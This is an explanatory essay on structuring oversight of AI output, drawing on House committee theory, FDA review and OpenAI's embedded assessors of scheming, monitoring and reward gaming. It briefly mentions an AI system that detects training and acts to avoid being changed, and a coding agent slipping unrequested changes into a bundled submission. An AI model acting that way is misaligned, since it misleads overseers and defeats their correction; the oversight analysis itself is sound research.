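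Suppose an AI writes a program with one module for uploading files and another for loading plug-ins (small programs that add features). The upload module lets any customer save any file in a shared folder. Its reviewer checks whether a harmful file could do damage there and finds a note that the folder is only for storage. A stored file that nothing runs is harmless, so the reviewer approves the module.

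The plug-in module runs every program it finds in the same folder when the system starts. Its reviewer asks who can put programs there and finds a note that only administrators can. Administrators are allowed to install programs, so this reviewer also approves.

Together, the two modules let any customer run any program on the company's computers. Each reviewer judged their own module correctly but relied on a false statement about the rest of the system, which nobody was assigned to check. More time with their own module wouldn't have helped. One security reviewer with both modules would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

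A table with a row for each part and a column for each kind of problem shows such gaps before the review starts. The table below adds a payments module and gives each pair of modules its own row.

| | Security | Correctness | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Storage engineer | Storage engineer | Lawyer |
| Plug-ins | Platform engineer | Platform engineer | Nobody |
| Payments | Payments engineer | Payments engineer | Lawyer |
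| Uploads with plug-ins | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Uploads with payments | Nobody | Payments engineer | Lawyer |
| Plug-ins with payments | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The review looks almost complete without the last three rows, with only one of nine cells empty. Adding those rows brings the total to eight empty cells out of 18, including the one that contains the fault. Some empty cells are fine. If plug-ins never touch personal data, a lawyer has little to check there, but the principal should choose deliberately to leave that cell empty. A full table for 12 parts and four kinds of problem would have 48 cells for single parts and 264 for pairs, so the only pairs it is practical to list are those that share data, files or permissions. The table also can't show a kind of problem that nobody thought to give a column.

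### Bills that belong to several committees

The US House of Representatives assigns bills to committees by subject, but many bills fall under more than one committee. Since 1975 the Speaker has been able to send a bill to several committees, a practice called multiple referral. The House hoped this would improve legislation by drawing on wider expertise and contain disputes over committee territory.

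*Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s* (Krutz and Cullison, 2008) tracked 2,649 bills on agriculture, the environment, education, health care and telecommunications from 1991 to 1998. About a third went to more than one committee, and five bills went to nine. Bills sent to more than one committee were more likely to get a hearing than bills sent to only one (16.5% compared with 13.3%), presumably because any of the committees could take them up. But they were less likely to become law (1.8% compared with 3.6%).

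The rules changed halfway through this period, when Republicans took control of the House in 1995 and put one lead committee in charge of each shared bill. Krutz and Cullison estimated the effect of multiple referral at each stage among bills that had survived the previous stage, controlling for the sponsor's party and seniority and the number and party mix of co-sponsors. The table gives the largest change due to multiple referral in their model, in percentage points.

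| Stage | 1991–94, no lead committee | 1995–98, lead committee |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a hearing | +8 | No clear effect |
| Approval in committee | −26 | No clear effect |
| Passage by the House | −37 | −33 |

Having a lead committee seems to have solved the problem in committee but not on the floor, where the whole House votes. The evidence is suggestive at best. The rules changed at the same time as the majority party, and the floor estimate for the later period rests on just 99 bills. The model also doesn't account for how complicated bills are. Those sent to several committees tend to be more complicated, so some would have failed anyway. The study doesn't measure whether the bills were any good, and extra committees may have stopped some that deserved to fail.

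The evidence about delay is indirect, because Krutz and Cullison counted how many bills passed, not how long they took. Earlier research they cite found that other committees usually wait to see whether the lead committee will act, and that Speakers rarely set deadlines. A House bill dies if it has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, so some of the bills that failed may have been delayed until the Congress ended.

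The lesson for AI review is that one reviewer should be in charge when several share an item. Each added reviewer who can block the item adds another point where it can stall, and a lead can settle disagreements before they reach the principal. The size of the effects probably does not carry over, because committees represent interests and bargain over what a bill should do, while AI reviewers can examine the same output at the same time and have no voters to please. AI reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether something is faulty, which evidence can sometimes settle.

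### Drug review by discipline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns one person to bring the specialists' views together. When a company applies to sell a new drug, physicians at the agency assess its benefits and harms, statisticians check whether the trials support the claimed effect, toxicologists study the animal experiments, pharmacologists examine the dose and chemists examine the manufacturing. They write up their conclusions by discipline. A cross-discipline team leader then compares the conclusions, deals with any conflicts and recommends a decision to the official who signs it.

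This helps with faults that appear only when two findings are combined. Suppose toxicologists see liver damage in animals at four times the normal human exposure, which looks like a comfortable margin. Pharmacologists find that patients with weak kidneys clear the drug slowly and reach four times the normal exposure, which would be acceptable for a harmless drug. Someone has to put the two findings together to see that these patients are in danger.

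A team leader can't guarantee that the agency resolves a conflict well. In 2021 the FDA's clinical reviewers thought the trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, showed a benefit, but the statistical reviewer thought they did not. The agency approved the drug on different grounds. The drug reduced a protein deposit in the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The decision was highly controversial, but the agency published the reviews, so outsiders could see who had disagreed and why.

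A principal who oversees an AI system can copy the FDA's practice of requiring separate written verdicts and naming a person who must answer for conflicts between them. The FDA also aims to decide on most standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months of accepting them, so a disagreement can't easily drag on as it can in the House. But drug applications have a standard format with a section for each discipline, and the agency has had decades to learn which disciplines it needs. A principal who receives a million lines of unfamiliar code has no such format or experience to rely on.

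### OpenAI's four outside assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations examine its safety work from the inside (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The organisations are Apollo; METR and Transluce, which are nonprofit evaluators; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The scopes in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

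| Assessor | What it examines | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Training, safety tests and use inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Training runs |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
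| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Selected tests, models and transcripts |

OpenAI has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

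These scopes mix all three ways of dividing review. METR's first assignment covers one part of the work, a single training run, while Apollo covers one kind of problem across several stages. Some of the overlap looks useful. If METR finds misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, Transluce is well placed to explain why the tests missed it, provided the two can share findings.

The four scopes also appear to leave at least one gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from an AI governance research organisation, recommends that assessments cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its AI agents, what security controls and permissions the agents have, and whether its models are aligned. The four scopes deal with alignment and monitoring, but none has security controls and permissions as its stated focus. This matters because someone has to examine both monitoring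 and permissions to know whether the combination is safe. A monitor that takes ten minutes to raise an alarm may be good enough if an agent can do little damage in that time, and broad permissions may be acceptable if the monitor reacts within seconds.

Little is public about who covers problems that fall between the reviewers' scopes. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise concerns with it directly. The committee could look for gaps, but Transluce's published terms don't assign that job to the committee or anyone else. Apollo has said it will list the questions it could not assess, and Transluce will report any access that OpenAI refused. These disclosures should show where each scope fell short, but a problem outside all four scopes might not appear in any of the reports. OpenAI's own staff may still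 catch it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), they use fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Unlike a drug company at the FDA, OpenAI helps set the boundaries of its own review. Constantin reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company had named four areas for outside assessors to work on. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. Talking to employees is one of the few ways outsiders can learn about problems outside their assigned scope. OpenAI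 told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's work may turn out narrower than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training".

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried a broader remit, reviewing each participating company as a whole. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. An assessor with this remit can check whether the monitoring suits the AI's permissions, but has less time to examine each. A sensible arrangement would assign the narrow questions to specialists and make one assessor responsible for how their findings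 fit together.

### How much overlap is worth paying for

Reviewers can cover interactions between parts if their assignments overlap, but full overlap takes much more reading. To cover all 66 pairs among 12 parts, a principal could sort the parts into four groups of three and assign each pair of groups to a different reviewer. Six reviewers would then read six parts each, and every part would be read three times. For the 300,000-line program, this raises the reading time from 1,000 hours to 3,000. If only three important interactions cross the boundaries, one extra reviewer can cover them by reading at most six parts, which adds at most 500 hours. This targeted overlap requires knowing which interactions are important.

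Overlap can also cause disputes over jurisdiction. The research that Krutz and Cullison review found that some House committees draft bills in a way that limits other committees' influence, which worsens conflict and can defeat a bill that might otherwise have passed. Committees that often share bills tend to develop routines for doing so. AI reviewers have no jurisdiction to defend, but the teams that run them might, for instance if a security team and a product team disagree about whose model has the final say. The Senate mostly avoids the problem by sending fewer than 2% of its bills to multiple committees. It can do this partly because its members sit on overlapping committees and can carry information between them. A simple way to apply the same idea to AI oversight is to have one reviewer cover two remits.

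The most serious drawback of overlap is that each reviewer may assume another has checked. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of faults. Two reviewers who work just as hard and make independent mistakes catch 96% together. If each relies on the other and catches only 50%, they catch 75% together, less than one reviewer working alone. The pair does better only if each still catches more than about 55%. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly for this reason.

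An AI model can't put in less effort because of other reviewers it doesn't know about, so the principal can prevent this by not telling it about them. It is harder to hide other reviewers from people, and some of the approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted may have come from reviewers who were leaving the work to the machines. Where reviewers' areas overlap, the principal should still make one reviewer responsible for each cell of the table, and should ask the others for their verdicts before they see that reviewer's.

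## When should a legislature trust its committees?

After a principal sets each reviewer's remit, it must still decide what to do with the verdicts. One option is *deference*, which means accepting a verdict without checking the matter oneself. Members of the US Congress have long deferred to its committees, and political scientists disagree about why. Committees may know more than other members, be able to punish those who oppose them, or have the backing of party leaders. Of these, only superior knowledge would give the principal of an AI system a good reason to defer to its reviewers.

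### What a standing committee does

A standing committee is a permanent panel of legislators responsible for one subject, such as agriculture or the armed forces. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) describes how these committees handle bills in the House of Representatives. When a bill arrives, the committee can reject it, ignore it or write a new one on the same subject. Most bills never reach the floor, meaning the full House. If the members want a bill to advance, they go through it section by section, vote on changes and report it to the floor.

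For a major bill, the House then decides how much the floor may change. Under an *open rule*, members can amend the committee's bill freely. Under a *closed rule*, they can only accept the bill or reject it, which keeps existing law in place. Many rules fall in between, for instance by allowing a few listed amendments. In software terms, an engineer who can request changes to a pull request works under an open rule, and one who can only merge or refuse it works under a closed rule.

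*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) traces the House's limits on amendments to the late nineteenth century. It quotes Woodrow Wilson, who wrote in 1907 that the House no longer debated because "It has not the time." But lack of time doesn't fully explain closed rules, which bar amendments. A majority of the House has to approve each one, so members are voting to give up their own right to change the bill.

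### Deference as part of a bargain

*The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) assumes that legislators want to win re-election and represent different local interests. Almost none of these interests has a majority, so members must trade votes. Suppose some members want dams and others want an agency that will regulate an industry for years. They agree to support each other's bills. Once the dams are built, the members who wanted them could join a new majority and abolish the agency. The agency's supporters can foresee this and may refuse the deal.

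Committees make the deal safer because, if the agency's supporters control the committee responsible for it, they can refuse to send the House any bill that would abolish it. In Weingast and Marshall's model, members keep their committee seats for as long as they win re-election, so the protection lasts. A member from a farming district leaves dams to others so that they will leave farming to her, and neither side has to think the other's bills are good.

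Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, noticed a gap in explanations of this kind. A House majority can force a bill out of committee with a petition signed by 218 members, and it can rewrite a committee's bill on the floor. Shepsle and Weingast argue that the committee's real protection is the conference that follows. The House and Senate must pass identical texts, and at the time nearly all major bills went to a conference, where members of both chambers negotiated a final version. Committee members filled these conferences, so they could veto anything the floor had done against their wishes. Other members therefore had little reason to oppose the committee on the floor, since they would lose in conference.

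In Shepsle and Weingast's data on successful conferences from 1981 to 1983, the House sent members from outside the responsible committees less than 1% of the time when ordinary legislation went to conference. They also report that, from 1973 to 1982, amendments to House spending bills passed 81% of the time when the subcommittee's chairman supported them and 26% of the time when he opposed them. Committees could also punish opponents. When Senator James Buckley of New York proposed fifty amendments to a public works bill, each removing a project from a different state, the committee's chairman supported only the one that removed New York's project. The Senate approved that amendment and rejected the other 49.

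The conference data show that committees had a late veto, but the figures on amendments are harder to interpret. Members may have followed the chairman because they feared him, or because he knew which amendments were bad. He may also have supported amendments he expected to pass anyway. Congress now sends few bills to conference, so the late veto can't explain much of the deference that remains.

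### Deference to the party

Weingast and Marshall assumed that parties do not constrain individual members. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, argue that organisations outside the legislature keep its institutions and coalitions stable. In the party account of committees, leaders give good seats to loyal members and use committees to control which bills advance, so majority members who accept a committee's bill are deferring to their leaders.

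Changes since the 1970s support this account. Party leaders assign members to committees, and Ambrus and colleagues note that the Rules Committee, which drafts the terms of debate for major bills, has served the House leadership since reforms in that decade. Glassman (2025) reports in *How oversight got overlooked* that Republicans cut committee funding by a third in 1995, and that it has never recovered in real terms. They also limited chairs to six years, and both parties abandoned the strict seniority system that had protected members' positions. Glassman, a former congressional researcher, thinks that leaders wanted to centralise lawmaking and lost expertise as a side effect. If committees had controlled their subjects as securely as Weingast and Marshall supposed, leaders could hardly have weakened them so much.

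### Deference to knowledge

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's account, a legislature sets up committees to find out what policies will do. The full chamber defers to a committee when it believes the committee has learned something useful and is passing it on. The chamber therefore has reason to prefer committee members whose views are close to its own, since it can believe more of what they report. If committees existed to protect bargains between members, those with the strongest stake in each subject would fill them, and their views would often be far from the House average.

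Poole and Rosenthal, who estimate legislators' positions from their votes, found that most committees in most Congresses were not unusual in this way. Ambrus and colleagues cite the finding as support for the expertise account. But these estimates reflect a member's whole voting record, so they could miss an agriculture committee whose members are ordinary on most questions but want much larger farm subsidies than other legislators do.

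Ambrus and colleagues ran a further test on House bills from 2001 to 2011. In theory, the floor should give up its right to amend mainly when the person supplying the information has similar preferences. They treated the bill's sponsor as that person. The probability of a closed rule was close to one when the sponsor's position was close to the floor's, and close to zero for the most distant sponsors. They describe the variation around this pattern as large. More importantly, they used the majority leader's position to represent the floor's, so they found that sponsors who vote like the majority leader get protection from amendments. The party account predicts that at least as well as this theory does.

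An earlier review by Groseclose and King compared several theories of committees with known facts about Congress and concluded that no theory fitted them all. Legislatures probably defer for a mixture of the reasons these theories give. The expertise account is still the most useful for a principal deciding when to defer, because it can show how much a biased expert will reveal and how the rules affect this.

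### How the expertise model works

Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that legislators choose policies but care about outcomes, and that something unknown comes between the two:

*x* = *p* + *ω*.

Here *p* is the policy, *ω* is the unknown state of the world and *x* is the outcome. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The floor wants an outcome of 0 and loses *x*², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The committee wants an outcome of *b*, its bias, and loses (*x* − *b*)². It can learn the exact state, but doing so adds *k* to its loss.

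The floor first chooses an open or closed rule. The committee then decides whether to learn the state, and proposes a bill. The floor knows the committee's bias and whether it learned the state, but not what it found. The floor infers what it can from the bill and makes the final choice.

For example, suppose wheat will sell for between $4 and $5 a bushel, and Congress will add a subsidy. The market price is the state, the subsidy is the policy, and the total farmers receive is the outcome. The floor wants farmers to receive $5. The agriculture committee wants them to receive $5.05, which is a bias of 0.05. If nobody knows the price, the floor's best choice is a 50-cent subsidy. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of 29 cents.

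### How much a biased expert can reveal

Suppose the committee knows the price and can report anything it likes, and the floor can amend freely. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because the sender loses nothing by sending them and the listener can't verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information cheap talk can convey, and Gilligan and Krehbiel built on their analysis.

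The committee can't credibly report an exact figure. If the floor believed every report to the cent, the committee would add 5 cents to the shortfall. The floor would learn to subtract 5 cents, so the committee would add 10, and so on. Reporting a range avoids this problem because the committee can't exaggerate by a small amount. With a bias of 0.05, the committee can credibly distinguish three ranges.

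| True shortfall below $5 | Subsidy the floor chooses |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 cents | 7 cents |
| 13 to 47 cents | 30 cents |
| 47 cents to $1 | 73 cents |

If the true shortfall is 10 cents, the committee wants a subsidy of 15 cents. An honest report gets it 7 cents, which is 8 too few. Claiming that the shortfall is in the next range gets it 30 cents, which is 15 too many, so the committee tells the truth. If the shortfall is at the boundary of 13.3 cents, the committee wants 18.3 cents, which is equally far from both subsidies. The same must hold at every boundary, which determines where the boundaries fall and makes each range wider than the one before by four times the bias.

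In general, the number of ranges *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the floor's expected loss is

1 ÷ (12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1) ÷ 3.

With a bias of 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four would give 1.2, so *N* is 3. The expected loss is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.016. The floor's typical error falls from 29 cents to 13 cents.

| Committee's bias | Ranges it can report | Floor's expected loss |
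|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be wider than the first by the whole width of the scale. That leaves no room for a first range, so the committee has only one possible report and the floor learns nothing from it, however expert the committee is. The figures in the table are also the best case for the floor. If the floor expects the committee's reports to be meaningless and ignores them, the committee has no reason to make them meaningful.

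### Why a floor might give up its right to amend

Under a closed rule, the floor can't use the committee's information against the committee. Suppose existing law sets the subsidy at 50 cents. When the true shortfall is 80 cents, the committee proposes 85. The floor would rather pay 5 cents too much than 30 too little, so it accepts. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's solution, the committee gets exactly what it wants unless the shortfall is between 45 and 65 cents. The floor overpays by 5 cents most of the time, but it rarely makes a large mistake. Its expected loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.016 under the open rule.

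The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to find out the price. *Gilligan Krehbiel (1987)*, a set of study notes from 2016, gives the highest cost a committee will bear under each rule. For a bias of 0.05, that cost is 0.067 under the open rule and 0.085 under the closed rule. If learning costs 0.075, the floor gets an informed committee only by giving up its right to amend. Under the open rule, the floor gains as much from the committee's learning as the committee does but bears none of the cost, so a committee may refuse to do work that would be worthwhile for the two together.

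These benefits shrink as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.15, the floor's expected loss is 0.041 under the closed rule and 0.043 under the open rule, so the closed rule gains the floor almost nothing. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that the floor should grant closed rules to moderate committees and refuse them to very extreme ones. For those in between, the floor should give up the right to amend only if the committee wouldn't otherwise learn the state. The model thus answers the puzzle about closed rules, but it also implies that they are a poor way to deal with a committee that wants something very different from the floor.

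### Two committees that want opposite things

The floor can do much better if it hears from two informed committees with opposite biases. Suppose a budget committee also knows the wheat price and wants farmers to receive $4.95. In a 1989 paper, Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed that if the two reports disagree, the floor ignores both and pays 50 cents. When the true shortfall is 80 cents, the agriculture committee wants to pay 85 and the budget committee 75. Both prefer 80 to 50, so both report 80.

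The threat fails when the shortfall is near the middle of its range. If the true shortfall is 55 cents, for example, the budget committee wants a subsidy of exactly 50 cents and can get it by disagreeing. With biases of 0.05 in each direction, the floor learns nothing when the shortfall is between 40 and 60 cents, and learns its exact size otherwise. The floor's expected loss falls to 0.0007, less than a twentieth of the loss with one committee under the same open rule.

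Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the floor could in principle learn everything by responding to disagreement in a way that punishes whichever committee lied. For example, if the agriculture committee reports 60 cents and the budget committee 55, the floor might pay 70. If the truth is 55 and the agriculture committee exaggerated, it ends up 10 cents from the 60 it wanted, when it would have been 5 cents away if it had told the truth. If the truth is 60 and the budget committee understated it, that committee ends up 15 cents from the 55 it wanted instead of 5. Since neither gains by lying, both tell the truth.

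This works only under an open rule or a milder restriction that lets both committees make proposals. Under a closed rule, the floor has just two options and can't choose a suitable punishment, so it never learns everything. The floor therefore has a strong reason to keep its right to amend when committees are opposed. For a single committee, or several that lean the same way, Krishna and Morgan concluded that a closed rule is better for the floor, because the better information outweighs its other losses however far apart the preferences are. Their result goes further than Gilligan and Krehbiel's because they found a better way for the two sides to play the same game.

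The mathematics is sound, but the behaviour is hard to believe. In the example, the floor has to pay 70 cents, and believe that this is the right amount, when neither committee has named a figure above 60. The theory allows this belief because honest committees never disagree, so nothing ever proves it wrong. But real committees disagree constantly, and a legislature would struggle to defend to voters a choice more extreme than either committee had suggested.

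### What happened in the laboratory

Observers of Congress usually can't tell what a committee privately knew, so they can't measure how much it revealed. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, avoided this problem by recreating the situation with undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The main sessions had 320 participants. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it only to the advisers, who each sent a number to a decision-maker. The decision-maker earned most by choosing the number the computer had drawn. One adviser earned most if the choice was 10 too high, and the other if it was 10 too low. In other sessions, these gaps were 20 instead of 10.

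Under the open rule, the decision-maker could choose any number. Under the closed rule, the decision-maker had to choose between one adviser's proposal and a status quo of 50, and the other adviser could only comment. Some groups had an open rule and a single adviser for comparison. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round, which made it hard for anyone to build a reputation for honesty.

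The table compares the decision-makers' average squared errors with predictions. The predictions for one adviser come from the formula for cheap talk, and the predictions for two advisers come from Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model. Someone who always chose 50 would have an average squared error of about 833.

| Arrangement | Bias 10, predicted | Bias 10, observed | Bias 20, predicted | Bias 20, observed |
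|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, open rule | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two opposed advisers, open rule | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
| Two opposed advisers, closed rule | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

Biased advice was much better than none in every arrangement, and advisers with smaller biases were more useful. Advisers didn't fully reveal what they knew, however. Krishna and Morgan's solution predicts zero error under the open rule at either level of bias, but the observed error more than tripled when the bias doubled. Single advisers were more informative than the theory predicts for self-interested people, as is common in such experiments.

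The second adviser helped less than expected. Average errors were 30% lower with two advisers than with one when the bias was 10, and 20% lower when it was 20, but neither difference was statistically significant. Battaglini and colleagues had only four independent groups for each arrangement, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

Their explanation, which they call the *confusion effect*, is that decision-makers sometimes ignored both reports and chose 50 when the two conflicted. With two advisers and a bias of 20, about 11% of choices were within half a point of 50, although the computer drew a number that close only 0.5% of the time. Such choices were significantly rarer with one adviser.

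Some of this may have been sensible. Advisers nearly always exaggerated in opposite directions, and with a bias of 20 their reports were 75 points apart on average. They often sent 0 and 100, and a decision-maker who receives that pair can do little better than choose 50. If so, better training for decision-makers would not have helped much, and the advisers would have needed a reason to exaggerate less.

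The closed rule mostly benefited the adviser who made the proposal. With a bias of 10, the final choice was within half a point of that adviser's favourite number in 60.5% of rounds, and within half a point of the decision-maker's own in 3%. Decision-makers did better under the open rule at both bias levels, but the difference was borderline significant at 10 and not significant at 20. In further sessions under the closed rule, the commenting adviser could name a range instead of a single number. With a bias of 10, the average error in these sessions was 75, compared with 131 in the main sessions, which suggests that the form of a report can matter as much as the rule.

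The participants were students choosing points on a line for about $16, which is very different from legislating. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on full revelation, because the participants knew each other's biases exactly and had 30 rounds of practice. It is weaker evidence about the value of a second adviser when a decision has more than one dimension. The researchers mention an earlier experiment by three of them that tested such decisions, and people did make better choices with two advisers.

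### Expertise that serves only one proposal

In the wheat example, anyone who learns the market price can use it to set any subsidy. Hirsch and Shotts, in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, argue that much committee work instead produces knowledge that is useful only for a particular policy. During the US health care reforms of 2009, one Senate committee worked out how to design an effective public insurance plan, which was no help to anyone who wanted a reform without one. By contrast, another committee found savings in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, that could have helped pay for almost any reform.

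In this model, a bill has a position, such as how far left or right it is, and a quality that everyone values. The committee can work to raise the quality. If the improvement is transferable, the floor can move the bill to its own preferred position and keep the added quality. If the improvement is specific to one proposal, the added quality is lost when the floor moves the bill.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The floor's preferred position is 0, the committee's is 1 and existing law is at 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between its preferred position and the final one. The committee's work always adds 0.49 to a bill's quality in this example, but the amount is random in the full model. The table shows how much the committee gains from doing the work, before subtracting the effort it takes.

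| | Open rule | Closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement fits any proposal | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Improvement fits only one proposal | 1.40 | 0.72 |

If the improvement is transferable and the rule is open, the floor keeps the improvement and moves the bill to 0, where it would have ended up anyway. The committee gains only the 0.49. Under a closed rule, the committee can place the bill at 0.86, the furthest point the floor still prefers to existing law, and gain 0.72. A committee that needs a gain of at least 0.6 to justify the work would therefore do it only under the closed rule, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model.

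When the improvement fits only one proposal, the open rule gives the committee more reason to work than the closed rule does. The floor can move the bill to 0, but it would lose the improvement, worth 0.49, so it accepts any position up to 0.7. If the committee does no work under the open rule, it gets a bill at 0, which it strongly dislikes. If it does no work under the closed rule, existing law stays at 0.5, which it dislikes much less. A committee that loses 1 by doing the work would do it under the open rule but not under the closed one. Hirsch and Shotts show that with this kind of expertise, the floor should always choose an open rule.

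The result removes much of the case for closed rules wherever the hard work lies in the details of one design. It also reveals a limit to the right to amend. In the example, the floor is free to change the bill and still ends up with one at 0.7, because every alternative is worse made. (When quality is certain, the committee takes the whole benefit for itself. In the full model, it has to choose a position before it knows how good the bill will be, so the floor often keeps some of the gain.)

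### What carries over to AI review

An AI system that writes a million lines of code is in much the same position as that committee. The principal may be entitled to change anything, but every change to a finished design means redoing part of the work, so the principal will usually accept the design as it is. A principal who lacks the review capacity to understand the code has even less choice and is effectively working under a closed rule. The principal can make the right to amend more useful by asking for two or three rough designs and choosing between them before the system completes one. It can also ask reviewers for findings that are useful whatever it decides. Reviewers might report, for example, that any customer can save a program in a shared folder. That finding helps with every possible repair, while a finished patch helps only someone who wants that patch.

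The models support choosing reviewers with opposed leanings. Training could reward one AI reviewer for reporting faults that prove to be real, and another for defending sound work against false alarms. The laboratory results suggest that this helps less than the models predict, especially if both reviewers exaggerate. A third reviewer can settle their disputes, as in Akinwande and colleagues' tests of opposed AI judges, so that the principal doesn't have to choose between two conflicting reports without help.

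The AI that did the work often knows the most about it, and the principal relies on a reviewer to pass on what it knows. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, by Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, studies a legislature in the same position, whose committee must get its information from a lobbyist. If the lobbyist's bias is small, the legislature does best with a committee that shares that bias and a closed rule. If the bias is large, it does best with a committee biased in the opposite direction and an open rule. By analogy, a principal who suspects that an AI system strongly favours getting its own work approved should pick a reviewer who leans towards rejection, and should not make that reviewer's verdict final.

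A committee decides whether learning is worth the effort, so the floor has to offer it influence in return, whereas a principal can buy more computation for an AI reviewer. But in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor can see whether the committee did the work, and a principal often can't tell whether a reviewer read the code or only skimmed it. Rewarding reviewers for quick verdicts, or for agreeing with the majority, would give them no reason to read carefully. The principal should reward verdicts that later evidence confirms, even though this is slower and some faults never come to light.

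Two assumptions behind all these models are much harder to meet. One is that the principal knows which way each reviewer leans and by how much. In the wheat example, suppose the floor believes the committee wants an extra 5 cents when it wants an extra 50. The committee will report the largest shortfall almost every time, and the floor will pay 73 cents. The floor's expected loss is then 0.130, compared with 0.083 if it had ignored the committee. Voters and journalists can learn a legislator's leanings from years of speeches and votes, but an AI model may have no such record, and a new version can behave differently from the last.

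Training makes the problem both easier and harder. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists cheap talk and delegation among the economic ideas that could help with AI alignment. It notes that developers can change an AI system's goals in response to what it does, which a legislature can't do to a committee. But a system that can tell it is in training may act to avoid being changed, and its record would then misrepresent its bias. The agenda also includes the question of what independence between AI models has to mean for methods that rely on it. Two reviewers built from the same model might share a bias even if the principal instructs them differently, which would remove the benefit of opposed committees.

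The other assumption is that a reviewer who makes the effort will understand the matter. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee that investigates learns the state exactly, and in the laboratory the advisers saw the number on a screen. Some AI output is too difficult for its reviewers to judge, however hard they work. Using two reviewers with opposed leanings doesn't help then, because both are guessing, and neither an open rule nor a closed one can get them to reveal what they don't know.

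## What goes wrong when everything is approved as one package?

Congress often votes on an *omnibus bill*, which combines many measures, often unrelated, and passes or fails as a whole, whereas models of legislative committees usually deal with one bill on one subject. Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, describes such a bill as a widely supported core with other measures attached, and says that members seldom know the attachments in detail. Senator Robert Byrd said "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity" when someone asked him what was in a 1998 spending package.

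An AI system can also submit its work as one package. A coding agent asked to fix ten bugs may return a single change that contains all ten fixes and something nobody requested, and the principal has to accept or reject the whole change.

### How a good package carries a bad rider

A *rider* is a provision that would struggle to pass alone, so someone attaches it to a bill. Suppose a bill contains ten measures, each worth +1 to a majority of legislators, and a party leader attaches a rider worth −6 to them. The package is still worth +4, so they should approve it. If they could vote on each part separately, they would pass the ten measures, reject the rider and end up with +10.

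A more valuable package can carry a worse rider. Let *n* be the number of good measures, *v* the value of each, and *c* the harm that follows if legislators reject everything. They should accept any rider that costs them less than

*n* × *v* + *c*.

| Package | Value of the good measures | Harm if legislators reject it | The rider must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five measures | 5 | 0 | 5 |
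| Ten measures | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten measures that keep the government open | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In the last row, legislators should accept even a rider that lowers their payoff by 29, because the package is then worth −19, slightly better than a shutdown at −20.

This calculation assumes that legislators know about the rider. If they don't, a rider that does 15 units of harm can pass with measures worth only 10. Voting without reading can still be reasonable. If hidden riders usually do about 3 units of harm, an unread package with measures worth 10 should bring a net gain of about 7. But the usual harm is unlikely to stay at 3 once the people who assemble packages notice that nobody reads them.

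More reading time may expose a rider hidden in a bill, but legislators who already know about a rider and tolerate it need a way to remove it.

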